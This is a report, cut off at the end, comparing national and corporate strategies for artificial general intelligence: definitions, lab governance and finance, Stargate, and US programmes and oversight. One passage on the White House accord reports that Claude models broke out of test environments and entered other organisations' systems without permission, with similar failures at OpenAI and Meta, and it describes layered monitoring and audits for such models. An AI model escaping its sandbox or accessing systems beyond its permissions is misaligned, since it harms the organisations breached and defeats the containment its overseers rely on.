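# National strategies for artificial general intelligence: goals, organisation and resources compared

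## What a national strategy for general AI consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level or better across most mental tasks. There is no agreed test for it, and people disagree about whether it already exists. Several companies have said they intend to build it, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, according to *AGI*, a short briefing from the AI evaluation organisation METR. Some governments now plan for AGI, fund it, or try to stay close to whoever builds it first. Their plans differ from ordinary national AI strategies, which deal mostly with research grants, skills, ethical rules and the use of existing tools in offices and hospitals.

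Superintelligence, a step beyond AGI, is AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. American documents may instead use "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the US administration has done since September 2026.

### Competing definitions of AGI

An early definition of AGI came from security studies. In a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, which METR cites, Mark Gubrud described systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where a human mind would otherwise be needed. Later writers have used other measures of AGI, which do not agree with one another.

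*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, the researchers grouped the mental abilities that psychologists have identified over a century of intelligence testing under ten headings, each worth a tenth of the marks, and adapted human tests for AI models. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and remember them. Newer models may well score differently, but GPT-5's results show that an average can hide very uneven abilities.

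OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI by the work it can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". AGI is still the company's mission in the policy agenda it published in June (OpenAI, 2026). Much valuable work is physical, and Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, read the charter's wording as arguably covering most physical labour, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills.

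Other researchers reserve the word for AI that improves itself. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe this as the automation of all or nearly all AI research and development. Each improved system would then help build the next, speeding up progress.

A system could pass one of these tests and fail another. A model that can run the whole cycle of AI research, from the first idea to the finished training run, but can't do physical work and does badly at jobs that rest on unwritten know-how, such as handling a difficult client, would be AGI under the self-improvement definition but not under OpenAI's. A model that does most office work dependably but never has an original research idea would fail the self-improvement definition, and whether it met OpenAI's would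 depend on how much physical labour counts. Negele and colleagues think AI research might well be automated before office work, because progress tends to be fastest where success is clear and feedback is quick.

Some scholars hold that AGI is already here. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that if individual people have general intelligence, then current language models have it too. They reason that perfection is the wrong standard because nobody is good at everything. According to Johnson's account of the essay for the University of California, they also reject profit as a test, since earning money is something an intelligent system may do, not part of what makes it intelligent. METR lists a profit-based definition that press reports attributed to Microsoft and OpenAI, in which AGI is a system that generates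 $100 billion in profits. The four scholars have a good case about the meaning of "intelligence", but it would be of little use to a finance ministry, whose budget has to anticipate how the systems will affect jobs, tax receipts and weapons.

### How the definition changes what a government funds

If officials expect self-improving AI, a small lead could grow quickly, which is a reason to spend on a few very large computing centres, the people who can use them and security for both. If they expect AI to automate most work, more of the money should go to adoption (the spread of AI through firms, public services and products), retraining and, where physical labour counts, robots. Officials who prefer to measure AI against human abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, have a reason to fund basic research on weak spots such as memory.

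This is more reasoning than observation, because budgets seldom record the definition behind them. But there is some evidence that definitions influence policy advice. Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames held in 2024, participants' advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. Expected dates, which affect how governments plan, also vary with the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Slow adoption by firms does not explain the 69-year gap, because the survey defined full automation as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, whether or not anyone used them. Part of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions, which can shift answers by ten to fifteen years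 even when the definition stays the same.

Sarma and colleagues suggest matching the measure to the decision. Security agencies should watch what systems can do, because a dangerous ability matters even before it is widely sold, while labour and education ministries can wait for effects in the economy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further and replaces AGI as a policy threshold with specific high-stakes abilities, such as fully autonomous AI research. It argues that a system could threaten national security while still being unable to do everyday tasks such as folding clothes.

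Jan Krikke argues in Asia Times that the pursuit of AGI draws American resources towards ever larger models at a handful of private laboratories, sometimes away from adoption, infrastructure and workforce training. He gives no spending figures, and investors who fund a laboratory would not necessarily have paid for workforce training instead. But he is right that AGI is an unstable goal. A list of specific abilities is probably a better guide for safety rules. The vaguer term "AGI" is harder to give up in a comparison of national programmes, because company heads and officials use it when they set goals and ask for money.

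### Technical terms

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many uses. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the best performance reached anywhere at the time, so a model can lose that status within months. Neither term implies AGI, and neither does "general-purpose AI model", a category in EU law. Negele and colleagues point out that the bar for this category is much lower than for AGI.

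Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Governments may like it as a yardstick because it is easier to observe than a model's ability. Sarma and colleagues call it crude, since the same amount of compute can produce models of different quality.

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it, sometimes under licence conditions.

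Sovereign AI is AI that a country can train, change and run without permission from a foreign firm or government. A foreign open-weight model meets only part of this definition, because the country's engineers can run and change the model but depend on its foreign maker for the next one. Think tanks often use a less demanding standard. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes strategies that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises middle powers to build enough capacity of their own without trying to become self-sufficient.

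A benchmark index is a single score averaged from several tests, such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It is useful for ranking models at a given time but less reliable for comparing them over years. Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too near the top to be distinguished. Test questions also leak into training data, which inflates scores.

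### The five parts of a programme

Researchers usually compare national strategies by comparing documents. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded 74 of them by their goals, approaches and principles. Such documents show what governments have written down, but not necessarily what they can carry out. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a study of African policy, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) warn that governments may lack the capacity to act on the visionary language in their strategies. A programme to build or match frontier models is easier to judge by what goes into it, most of which falls into five parts: the stated goal, the organisation, the money, the chips and electricity, and the methods for doing more with less.

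The stated goal of a national strategy may be AGI by name, a domestic model close to the frontier, independence from foreign suppliers, or wider adoption of AI. Goals are easy to state, but without one nobody can tell whether a programme has succeeded.

The organisation consists of those who do the work and those who direct them. These may be a private laboratory, a ministry, a state-owned firm, or a group of companies competing for public support. A country may have strong laboratories but a government with little say over them.

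Published funding figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. Chatham House's paper puts the Stargate Project, which its backers announced in the United States in 2025, at $500 billion, all of it for AI infrastructure. Comparing that figure with a research ministry's yearly grants means comparing planned spending on buildings and chips with salaries already paid. It helps to ask who pays, over how many years, and how much of the announced sum they have spent.

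Chips and electricity are separate resources from money because money cannot always buy them. A foreign government can block sales of advanced chips with export controls, and a data centre cannot run until the grid has power for it. Negele and colleagues also treat computing, capital and energy separately when they assess Europe's position.

Methods for doing more with less include more efficient model designs, smaller models, building on someone else's open weights and training on the outputs of a stronger model. Rich laboratories use these methods too, but a poor programme may be unable to take part without them. Results, measured by index scores and adoption, have to be judged against all five parts of the strategy, since a middling model built on a small budget can be a greater achievement than a better one built on a large budget.

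### Which programmes count

Faveri and Bhasin found that 95 countries had published national AI strategies by the end of 2025. Most of these strategies never mention AGI. Of the 74 the researchers coded, 71 support national AI research and 68 support the ethical use of AI. Economic competitiveness is another common aim.

*AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) examined official AI documents from eleven countries and the EU and found that none addressed AGI. The sample is small and mixes laws with strategies (for the EU, the word counts use a law, the AI Act), so it cannot represent all 95. It does include the United States, China and Britain, where the term would be most likely to appear.

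Iluobe and Selvan read the AI strategies of thirteen African countries and the African Union and found that all of them present AI as a tool for development, with little attention to the risks of increasingly capable frontier systems. The lack of discussion about building AGI is unsurprising, since the continent mostly uses frontier AI built elsewhere, and Iluobe and Selvan are more worried about the lack of discussion of its dangers.

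One exception is the European Commission, which anticipates in its AI Continent Action Plan (quoted by Negele and colleagues) that the next generation of frontier models could bring a leap towards AGI. But a government can expect AGI without trying to build it. Faveri and Bhasin report that newer strategies also give more weight to computing and to data under national control, which brings some governments closer to building models, whether or not they mention AGI.

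A search for "AGI" would therefore miss a government that spends heavily on a near-frontier model but calls it something else. Under a better test, a programme counts if it either names general AI as a goal or funds foundation models meant to approach the best in the world. Private laboratories can meet this test as well as states. A programme can qualify by stating the goal without funding it, which is one reason to look at money and chips as well as goals.

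Canada's strategy of June 2026 includes free AI training for everyone in the country and up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements for young people by 2031, according to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a study of how Canadian adults might judge the strategy. Those commitments concern skills and adoption, so they would not qualify on their own as a strategy for general AI, though public funding for a Canadian developer trying to approach the frontier would.

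### Timeline

China, Canada and Finland published national AI plans in 2017. OpenAI issued its charter in April 2018 and launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Britain released its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, and the White House released its AI Action Plan that July. The Stargate Project and the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan also date from 2025. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, records that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Canada released its new strategy in June, and the US administration adopted the name "Super Intelligence" in September.

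## How the leading Western laboratories define and pay for the goal

National programmes for general AI measure themselves against five private laboratories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All are American firms except Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to Google's American parent company, Alphabet. The laboratories get nearly all their money from investors, customers and lenders.

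### What each laboratory says it is building

OpenAI still uses the term AGI in its formal documents. Its charter defines AGI by economically valuable work and makes an unusual promise that if another safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. In a 2023 essay, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that AGI could bring abundance, faster economic growth and new scientific knowledge, along with a serious risk of misuse and accidents. In August 2025 he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" because people define it in many different ways.

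Anthropic mostly avoids the term "artificial general intelligence". It gives its mission as ensuring "a safe transition through transformative AI", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written of "powerful AI" instead. The company's legal purpose is vaguer. In 2021 it was to develop advanced AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) found that every later version of its Delaware certificate up to 2024 replaces this with "the long term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, keeps the newer wording. None of these phrases sets a threshold for success.

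The same filing contains a more definite aim. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, describes the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The aim is very close to the self-improvement definition of AGI, though it is not called AGI.

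Anthropic describes what would follow in both hopeful and alarming terms. Amodei told investors that "we can create an age of miracles", according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. But the company's S-1 filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mowshowitz thinks the company still plays down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary ones.

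Google DeepMind's researchers have tried hardest to make AGI measurable. Their 2023 paper *Levels of AGI* grades systems by their performance and the range of tasks they cover. In a 2025 safety paper, the laboratory planned for AI that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and judged such a system plausible by 2030.

In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company wanted to build general intelligence and release it openly. By July 2025 the goal was "personal superintelligence", a tool to help each person pursue their own aims, and he had become more cautious about what Meta would release. xAI's stated purpose since 2023 has been to understand the universe. Its founder, Elon Musk, also talks about AGI, but neither goal has a test for whether it has been met.

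Meta could reach its goal by giving everyone a very capable assistant, without reaching any other laboratory's goal. A government that wants to know who is ahead therefore has to choose its own measure.

### Who can overrule the management

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and that purpose, but they largely decide how. As Anthropic has pointed out, this legal form permits directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them answerable to the public. Both firms have therefore placed another body above the board.

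At OpenAI that body is a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. Under the terms of an October 2025 reorganisation, which the company agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the profit-making company. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. The foundation also received about 26 per cent of the shares, compared with Microsoft's 27 per cent, though later investment will have diluted both stakes. However, almost the same people sat on both boards at the start, which makes the foundation a weaker outside check than its legal powers suggest.

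Legal powers can also fail in practice. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman, but he returned within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, says the trust's appointees have been a majority of the board only since 14 April 2026. The trustees choose their own successors. The four in office in October included the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Richard Fontaine, who runs CNAS, the think tank behind *Superpowers and AGI*. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body.

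The seven co-founders control the other three seats. They hold a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote but no claim on profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that this share lets each founder keep a say even after giving away 98 per cent of their ordinary shares. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

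Outside investors have very little say in Anthropic's decisions. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, in shares that have no vote on general matters. The public can buy voting shares but, according to the filing, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

The trust can thus replace most of the board, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Two of the founders are the chief executive and the chair, so the trust can check management only as long as the staff do not side with management. OpenAI's staff sided with its management in 2023.

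The other three laboratories have no separate body to protect a mission. Google DeepMind answers to Alphabet, and its founders' long attempt to win a more independent legal structure failed in 2021. Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by 2024, and since February 2026 it has been part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Whoever controls the parent company can set the laboratory's budget or change its purpose.

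### How money becomes a model

A laboratory commits much of its investors' money and its own revenue to long contracts for chips and computing capacity. Other companies usually build the data centres, often with borrowed money. The laboratory uses some of this capacity to train new models and the rest to serve customers. Because data centres take years to build, it has to sign many of these contracts before it knows how much revenue its next model will bring in.

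Anthropic's finances are the easiest to follow, since it had to publish them before listing on the stock market. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. In November it first sold shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO) that valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Anthropic (2026) put the proceeds at $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold shares. Seven chip and cloud companies paid another $26 billion in a private sale. The $81 billion figure in many headlines excludes the private sale and the extra shares the banks had an option to buy.

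Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). In November the company reported a run rate of $81 billion a year. A run rate extrapolates revenue from a short recent period to a full year, so it is a poor guide if growth changes, and the company warned in the same filing that growth might slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, 2026).

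The company's commitments are far larger, at roughly $900 billion by Zinner's count. Nearly all of this is for computing and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the November sales after fees, which comfortably covers the first year. The total commitments equal about eleven years of revenue at November's rate. The payments are spread over many years, but Anthropic is clearly counting on much higher revenue.

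Some of this money returns to the investors, because five of the seven companies in the private sale already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom sells it equipment, has offered to lend it money towards the bills, and now owns about $1 billion of its shares. Google's payment of about $10 billion came out of the $20 billion of further financing it had already promised on certain conditions. AMD's $2.5 billion likewise counts towards an earlier commitment of up to $5 billion. So $12.5 billion of the $26 billion was promised money that arrived early. The chips and data centres are real, but adding up every announcement would count some dollars twice.

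OpenAI has found it harder to raise money this autumn. In early October it was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, with revenue approaching $70 billion a year, according to *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026). By 6 November it had reportedly raised $11 billion at a lower valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Six days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) repeated a CNBC figure of $15 billion. But Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* reports that the round was still open on 2 December, with about $11 billion raised of a reduced $20 billion target, so $11 billion is probably the more reliable figure.

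OpenAI has also put off its IPO until 2027. Radar Digital puts OpenAI's operating losses at nearly 24 times Anthropic's. Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit in the third quarter, so the comparison must rest on a different period or measure. Even so, OpenAI seems to depend more on future investors than Anthropic does.

Alphabet and Meta can pay for much of their AI from existing businesses, chiefly advertising. In 2025 Alphabet had revenue of just over $400 billion and Meta about $200 billion. Alphabet spent roughly $91 billion on capital projects that year and Meta roughly $72 billion, much of it on data centres. Neither company publishes a separate cost for its frontier models. xAI's funding is even harder to isolate, because the $85.7 billion that SpaceX raised when it went public in June 2026 also has to cover rockets and satellites.

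### Stargate: announced, built and paid for

The Stargate Project is a venture to build data centres in the United States, with announced plans to invest up to $500 billion over four years. Its first investors were OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX, a state-backed fund from Abu Dhabi. The federal government offered help with building approvals but put no money into the venture. People often count it as American government spending, largely because the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced it at the White House with President Trump in January 2025.

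The $500 billion was a target, and the companies did not yet have all of the money. According to ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), a summary of an American trade report, it was still unproven eighteen months after the announcement that the plan could be turned into working infrastructure. In practice, Stargate has become a name for a group of separate sites, each with its own mix of landlords, lenders and chip owners.

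The site furthest along is in Abilene, Texas, where the first buildings began operating in 2025. Industrial Info Resources reported in *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* that this summer it was still the largest project in the state's $89.5 billion of active data-centre construction. Elsewhere in Texas, the developer Vantage is building a campus called Stargate Frontier for OpenAI. Thomas (2026) reported in the Cleanview newsletter, based on a picture of the site, that construction was well under way by October.

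State governments can decide when a site opens, even if they contribute no money, through permits for its power supply. Electricity has been a bottleneck at Frontier. The power company's first permit allowed 709 megawatts of gas engines, less than half of what the campus needs. In November the state replaced it with a permit for 620 engines and 2,582 megawatts, more than the output of two large nuclear reactors. Texas had just ended a two-month pause in such approvals, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on stopping all data-centre permits until the state has new safeguards.

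At a third site, in New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Epoch AI projects that by the end of 2028 the site will have computing power equal to 5.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022. The research firm SemiAnalysis warned in July that gas supply problems could delay the site by a year or two, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026). Epoch AI updated its page two months later, so its projection may already account for the problem.

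The New Mexico site, which has also met protests and lawsuits, costs $165 billion, according to *Oracle пообещала 2 ГВт возобновляемой энергии для Нью-Мексико* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology website. In 2025 the local county approved industrial revenue bonds for the same sum. These bonds give the developers property tax relief, a public subsidy worth a small fraction of the $165 billion, but do not commit the county's own money.

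OpenAI has since leased a 10-gigawatt data-centre campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to an August report (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That makes SoftBank both an investor in OpenAI and one of its landlords. In arrangements like these, shareholders and lenders pay upfront for the land, buildings and chips, and OpenAI repays them over many years through rent and computing fees. If OpenAI's revenue fell short, its landlords, suppliers and their lenders would take the first losses. Some investors already worry that rising interest rates could make debt unaffordable for several data-centre developers.

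In a comparison with state programmes, Stargate should be counted as private capital, with the tax relief and official help noted separately. Its backers have certainly spent much less so far than the total for all the sites they have announced.

### Whether profit and mission pull apart

Critics argue that people who invest this much money in the laboratories will want returns, and that returns will take priority over the mission to benefit humanity when the two conflict. In a paper that Fortune (2026) covered in June, critics judged Anthropic's safeguards better than OpenAI's but did not think Anthropic had solved the underlying problem. One critic told Fortune he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement if the company's structure kept it from getting a good price at its IPO. OpenAI has since delayed the IPO, but reports attribute the delay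 to its finances and pressure from investors, so his prediction remains untested.

Anthropic's IPO filing gives the critics some support. The company admits that the returns on its safety spending are unclear and that it needs to keep releasing new models to compete, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide arrangement.

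The firms reply that they need the money to have any influence over how AI turns out, because a laboratory that cannot afford to train frontier models cannot study their dangers at first hand or show rivals a safer way to build them. Amodei told investors that Anthropic must address the risks "as we have a viable business at the same time". When trading opened, he said there was a "gigantic difference" between paying little attention to safety and being obsessed with it, as Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports.

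Both companies also point to the charitable use of their profits. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, and the company has put about 5 per cent of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund. OpenAI argues that its foundation will have more to give away as the company grows. These promises weaken the criticism that the founders want personal wealth. They do less to answer the main criticism, because a foundation or fund whose assets are shares in an AI company has more to spend when the share price rises, and so also has a financial incentive to avoid an expensive delay.

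Competition seems to limit how far a laboratory will slow down alone, even one whose founders hold most of the votes and plan to give away most of their shares. This claim has better support than the broader one that profit always wins. A good test of the broader claim would be a decision in which a trust or foundation had to choose between caution and a great deal of money for its laboratory. OpenAI's crisis in 2023 is the nearest case, but the directors said they had lost confidence in Altman's candour and did not present it as a choice between safety and profit.

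## What the United States government adds to private laboratories

The United States government does not run a laboratory that is trying to build AGI. A commission that advises Congress proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, but neither Congress nor the president has set one up. Private companies decide what to build and raise the money. The government tries to speed up their construction projects, buys their models, brings them into public science, tests some before release, and restricts sales of advanced chips to foreign rivals. Officials usually describe the aim as winning a race. Scott Kupor, a senior member of the president's AI task force, said "we need to win" in an interview for Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026).

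### The AI Action Plan

America's AI Action Plan, which the administration published in July 2025, lists more than 90 tasks for federal agencies. It does not set AGI as a goal. It also came without a budget, so its cost depends on what each agency spends to carry it out.

Part of the plan addresses delays in building data centres. President Trump issued an accompanying order telling agencies to speed up federal permits for large AI data centres, including those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, by shortening environmental reviews and offering federal land. The plan also calls for existing power plants to stay open and for new ones to connect to the grid sooner. Faster permits cost the government little and can save a developer months. But a federal order cannot speed up state permits, such as the approval the Stargate Frontier campus needed from Texas for its gas engines.

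Another part promotes exports. Under a second order, groups of American companies can offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and federal lenders can support the sale with loans and guarantees. The administration wants allies to build on American technology before Chinese firms sell them an alternative. A buyer may get good AI quickly this way, but it would still depend on American firms for its next chips and models, so it would not have sovereign AI.

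### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025, is the closest thing the government has to a large AI programme of its own. The administration compared it to the Manhattan Project, and the order's text, published by the White House as *Launching the Genesis Mission*, opens with "a race for global technology dominance", but the programme aims to use AI to speed up science. According to Tech Policy Press, the order names six fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. The Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories, must combine their supercomputers with secure cloud computing and scientific datasets on one platform, and add foundation models trained for particular fields.

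The Genesis Mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). A model that predicts how a new alloy will behave could help meet that target without being close to general intelligence. Genesis also neither names AGI as its goal nor funds models meant to rival the best general ones, so it doesn't count as a programme for general AI on its own.

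By October 2026 the programme had 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Most are probably small. The latest second-phase awards total $159 million for twelve projects, an average of about $13 million each (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026). Most of the larger sums in the table below have only been promised or proposed.

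| Amount | Where it comes from | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More than $5 billion | About 15 federal agencies | Pledged |
| $2.5 billion | Companies, in computing, model access and other help | Pledged |
| $1.2 billion | White House request for a new office to run Genesis | Rejected by both chambers of Congress |
| Up to $467.8 million | Draft Senate bill, for Genesis work in three offices | Not yet law |
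| $265 million | 2025 budget law, for civilian and nuclear-security work | Enacted |

Every row but the last comes from Wilkinson (2026), *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The budget-law figure is from IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP also points out that most of the Department of Energy's spending on Genesis comes from its regular budget, including work that its Office of Science was already funding, so some of the money is not new. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

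A House Science Committee briefing paper shows that the White House's request moved the $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum from the Office of Science, whose budget would have fallen from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* presents the $1.2 billion as an increase from zero. The House bill gave the new office nothing and the Office of Science $8.53 billion, so the House seems to have objected to the transfer more than to spending on science. Temporary funding at last year's level runs out on 11 December.

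Gil told Wilkinson that a lack of money is limiting the programme's impact. Even if the agencies spent their whole $5 billion in one year, that would be about a fourteenth of what Anthropic alone must pay under its commitments in the twelve months after September.

### Government tests before release

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models before the public can use them. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it and gave it a central role in the Action Plan. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to PYMNTS's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Agree to US Government Oversight of New AI Models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had taken part since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined that month. Meta was then the only one of the five leading Western laboratories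 not taking part.

Officials took more interest after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in computer defences. On 2 June Trump signed an order that set up a more formal process. Agencies develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability and use the results to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release, and may help defenders of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and banks, to use it early. The Treasury is to coordinate efforts to find and repair software flaws.

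All of this is voluntary. *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that an earlier draft allowed for 90 days of access and that the final order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval. A developer that takes part may gain credibility and government business, but it must trust officials with its trade secrets. According to Curi, the government had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by October.

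The process gives defenders a head start against hacking, but it is less useful as a warning of AGI because the classified tests measure hacking ability. A model that could automate AI research might also be good at hacking, but the order does not require anyone to test whether a model can automate AI research.

Officials can also apply pressure outside the formal process. PYMNTS reports that the White House objected when Anthropic wanted to give more users access to its Mythos model, though officials had no power to license it.

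### What the "Super Intelligence" order changes

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter noted in November that the order leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged. Congress sets such definitions in its acts, which a president cannot amend by order. Trump therefore asked Congress to put the new term into law, as Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

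The new name covers simple prediction software as well as frontier models. Nine days after the order, the Department of Energy described its Genesis awards as advancing "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", although they funded the same kind of research projects as before. The order sets no goal of building superintelligence in the technical sense and provides no money for it.

### The accord and its deadlines

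On the same day, Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were the chip designer Nvidia and all five leading Western laboratories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it independently. An independent board committee receives their reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

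Before the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar failures. That is why the companies specifically promised that their models would not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Its signatories disagreed about how much it had achieved. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

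The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to announce by then how they plan to introduce technical controls, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The promise about boards is weaker, since each company only "will aim" to have its committee meet by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet every December deadline without anyone having audited a model.

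Kupor defends this approach by arguing that fixed rules would soon be out of date. He and other officials also believe that outside audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law, comparable to government oversight. Their reasoning is presumably that directors who have received a bad audit cannot easily tell investors that all is well. This argument has some force for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, because they are publicly traded and must publish regular disclosures. It has less force for OpenAI, which has put off its stock market listing. Another limit is that securities law protects investors, who may not mind a risk that falls mainly on other people.

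The accord mentions that laws or regulations might eventually follow, and the task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, has 120 days to work out recommendations. Curi describes a divided administration in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles have encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry that regulation would slow development or reduce competition.

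### Section 1535 and the Pentagon's plan for AGI

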